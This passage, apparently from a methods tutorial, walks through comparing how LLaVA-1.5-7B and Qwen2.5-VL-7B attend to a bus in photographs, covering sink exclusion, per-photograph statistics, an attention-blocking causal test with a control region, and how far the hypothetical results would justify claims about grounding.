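LLaVA's raw share of attention on the image is two and a half times that of Qwen2.5-VL, but most of that gap disappears when the text sink is excluded. Qwen2.5-VL is ahead in the last row, which is the relevant measure for the analyst's question. The bus covers an average of 10% of the image tokens.

Next, the analyst calculates the difference between the models for each photograph. If the differences average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error over 200 photographs is 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. The average difference is then well established for this kind of question. But if the differences are roughly normal, Qwen2.5-VL is ahead in only about 62% of photographs, so the average is a poor guide to any single photograph. Treating every head or token as a separate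 observation would make the interval far too narrow. The analyst can repeat the measurement with several wordings of the question to check whether the difference depends on the wording.

For the causal check, the analyst blocks the question's attention to the bus in the middle third of each network. As a control, she blocks an equally large region elsewhere in the photograph, at a similar distance from the edge. Suppose blocking the bus lowers the probability of the correct colour by 40% in LLaVA and 15% in Qwen2.5-VL, while the control lowers it by 3% in both. Both models then depend on this attention, but Qwen2.5-VL depends on it less, even though its attention is more concentrated. It may get the colour in other layers or from neighbouring tokens that already contain it.

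These results would justify writing that "On 200 questions about the colour of a bus, in the middle third of the layers and with sinks excluded, attention from the question to the image was more concentrated on the bus in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking this attention reduced the probability of the correct answer in both models, and reduced it more in LLaVA." They would not show that Qwen2.5-VL is better grounded in images, or that its vision encoder or newer backbone caused the difference. A claim about the backbone would require comparing two models with the same encoder and visual training but different backbones, preferably with several training runs of each.
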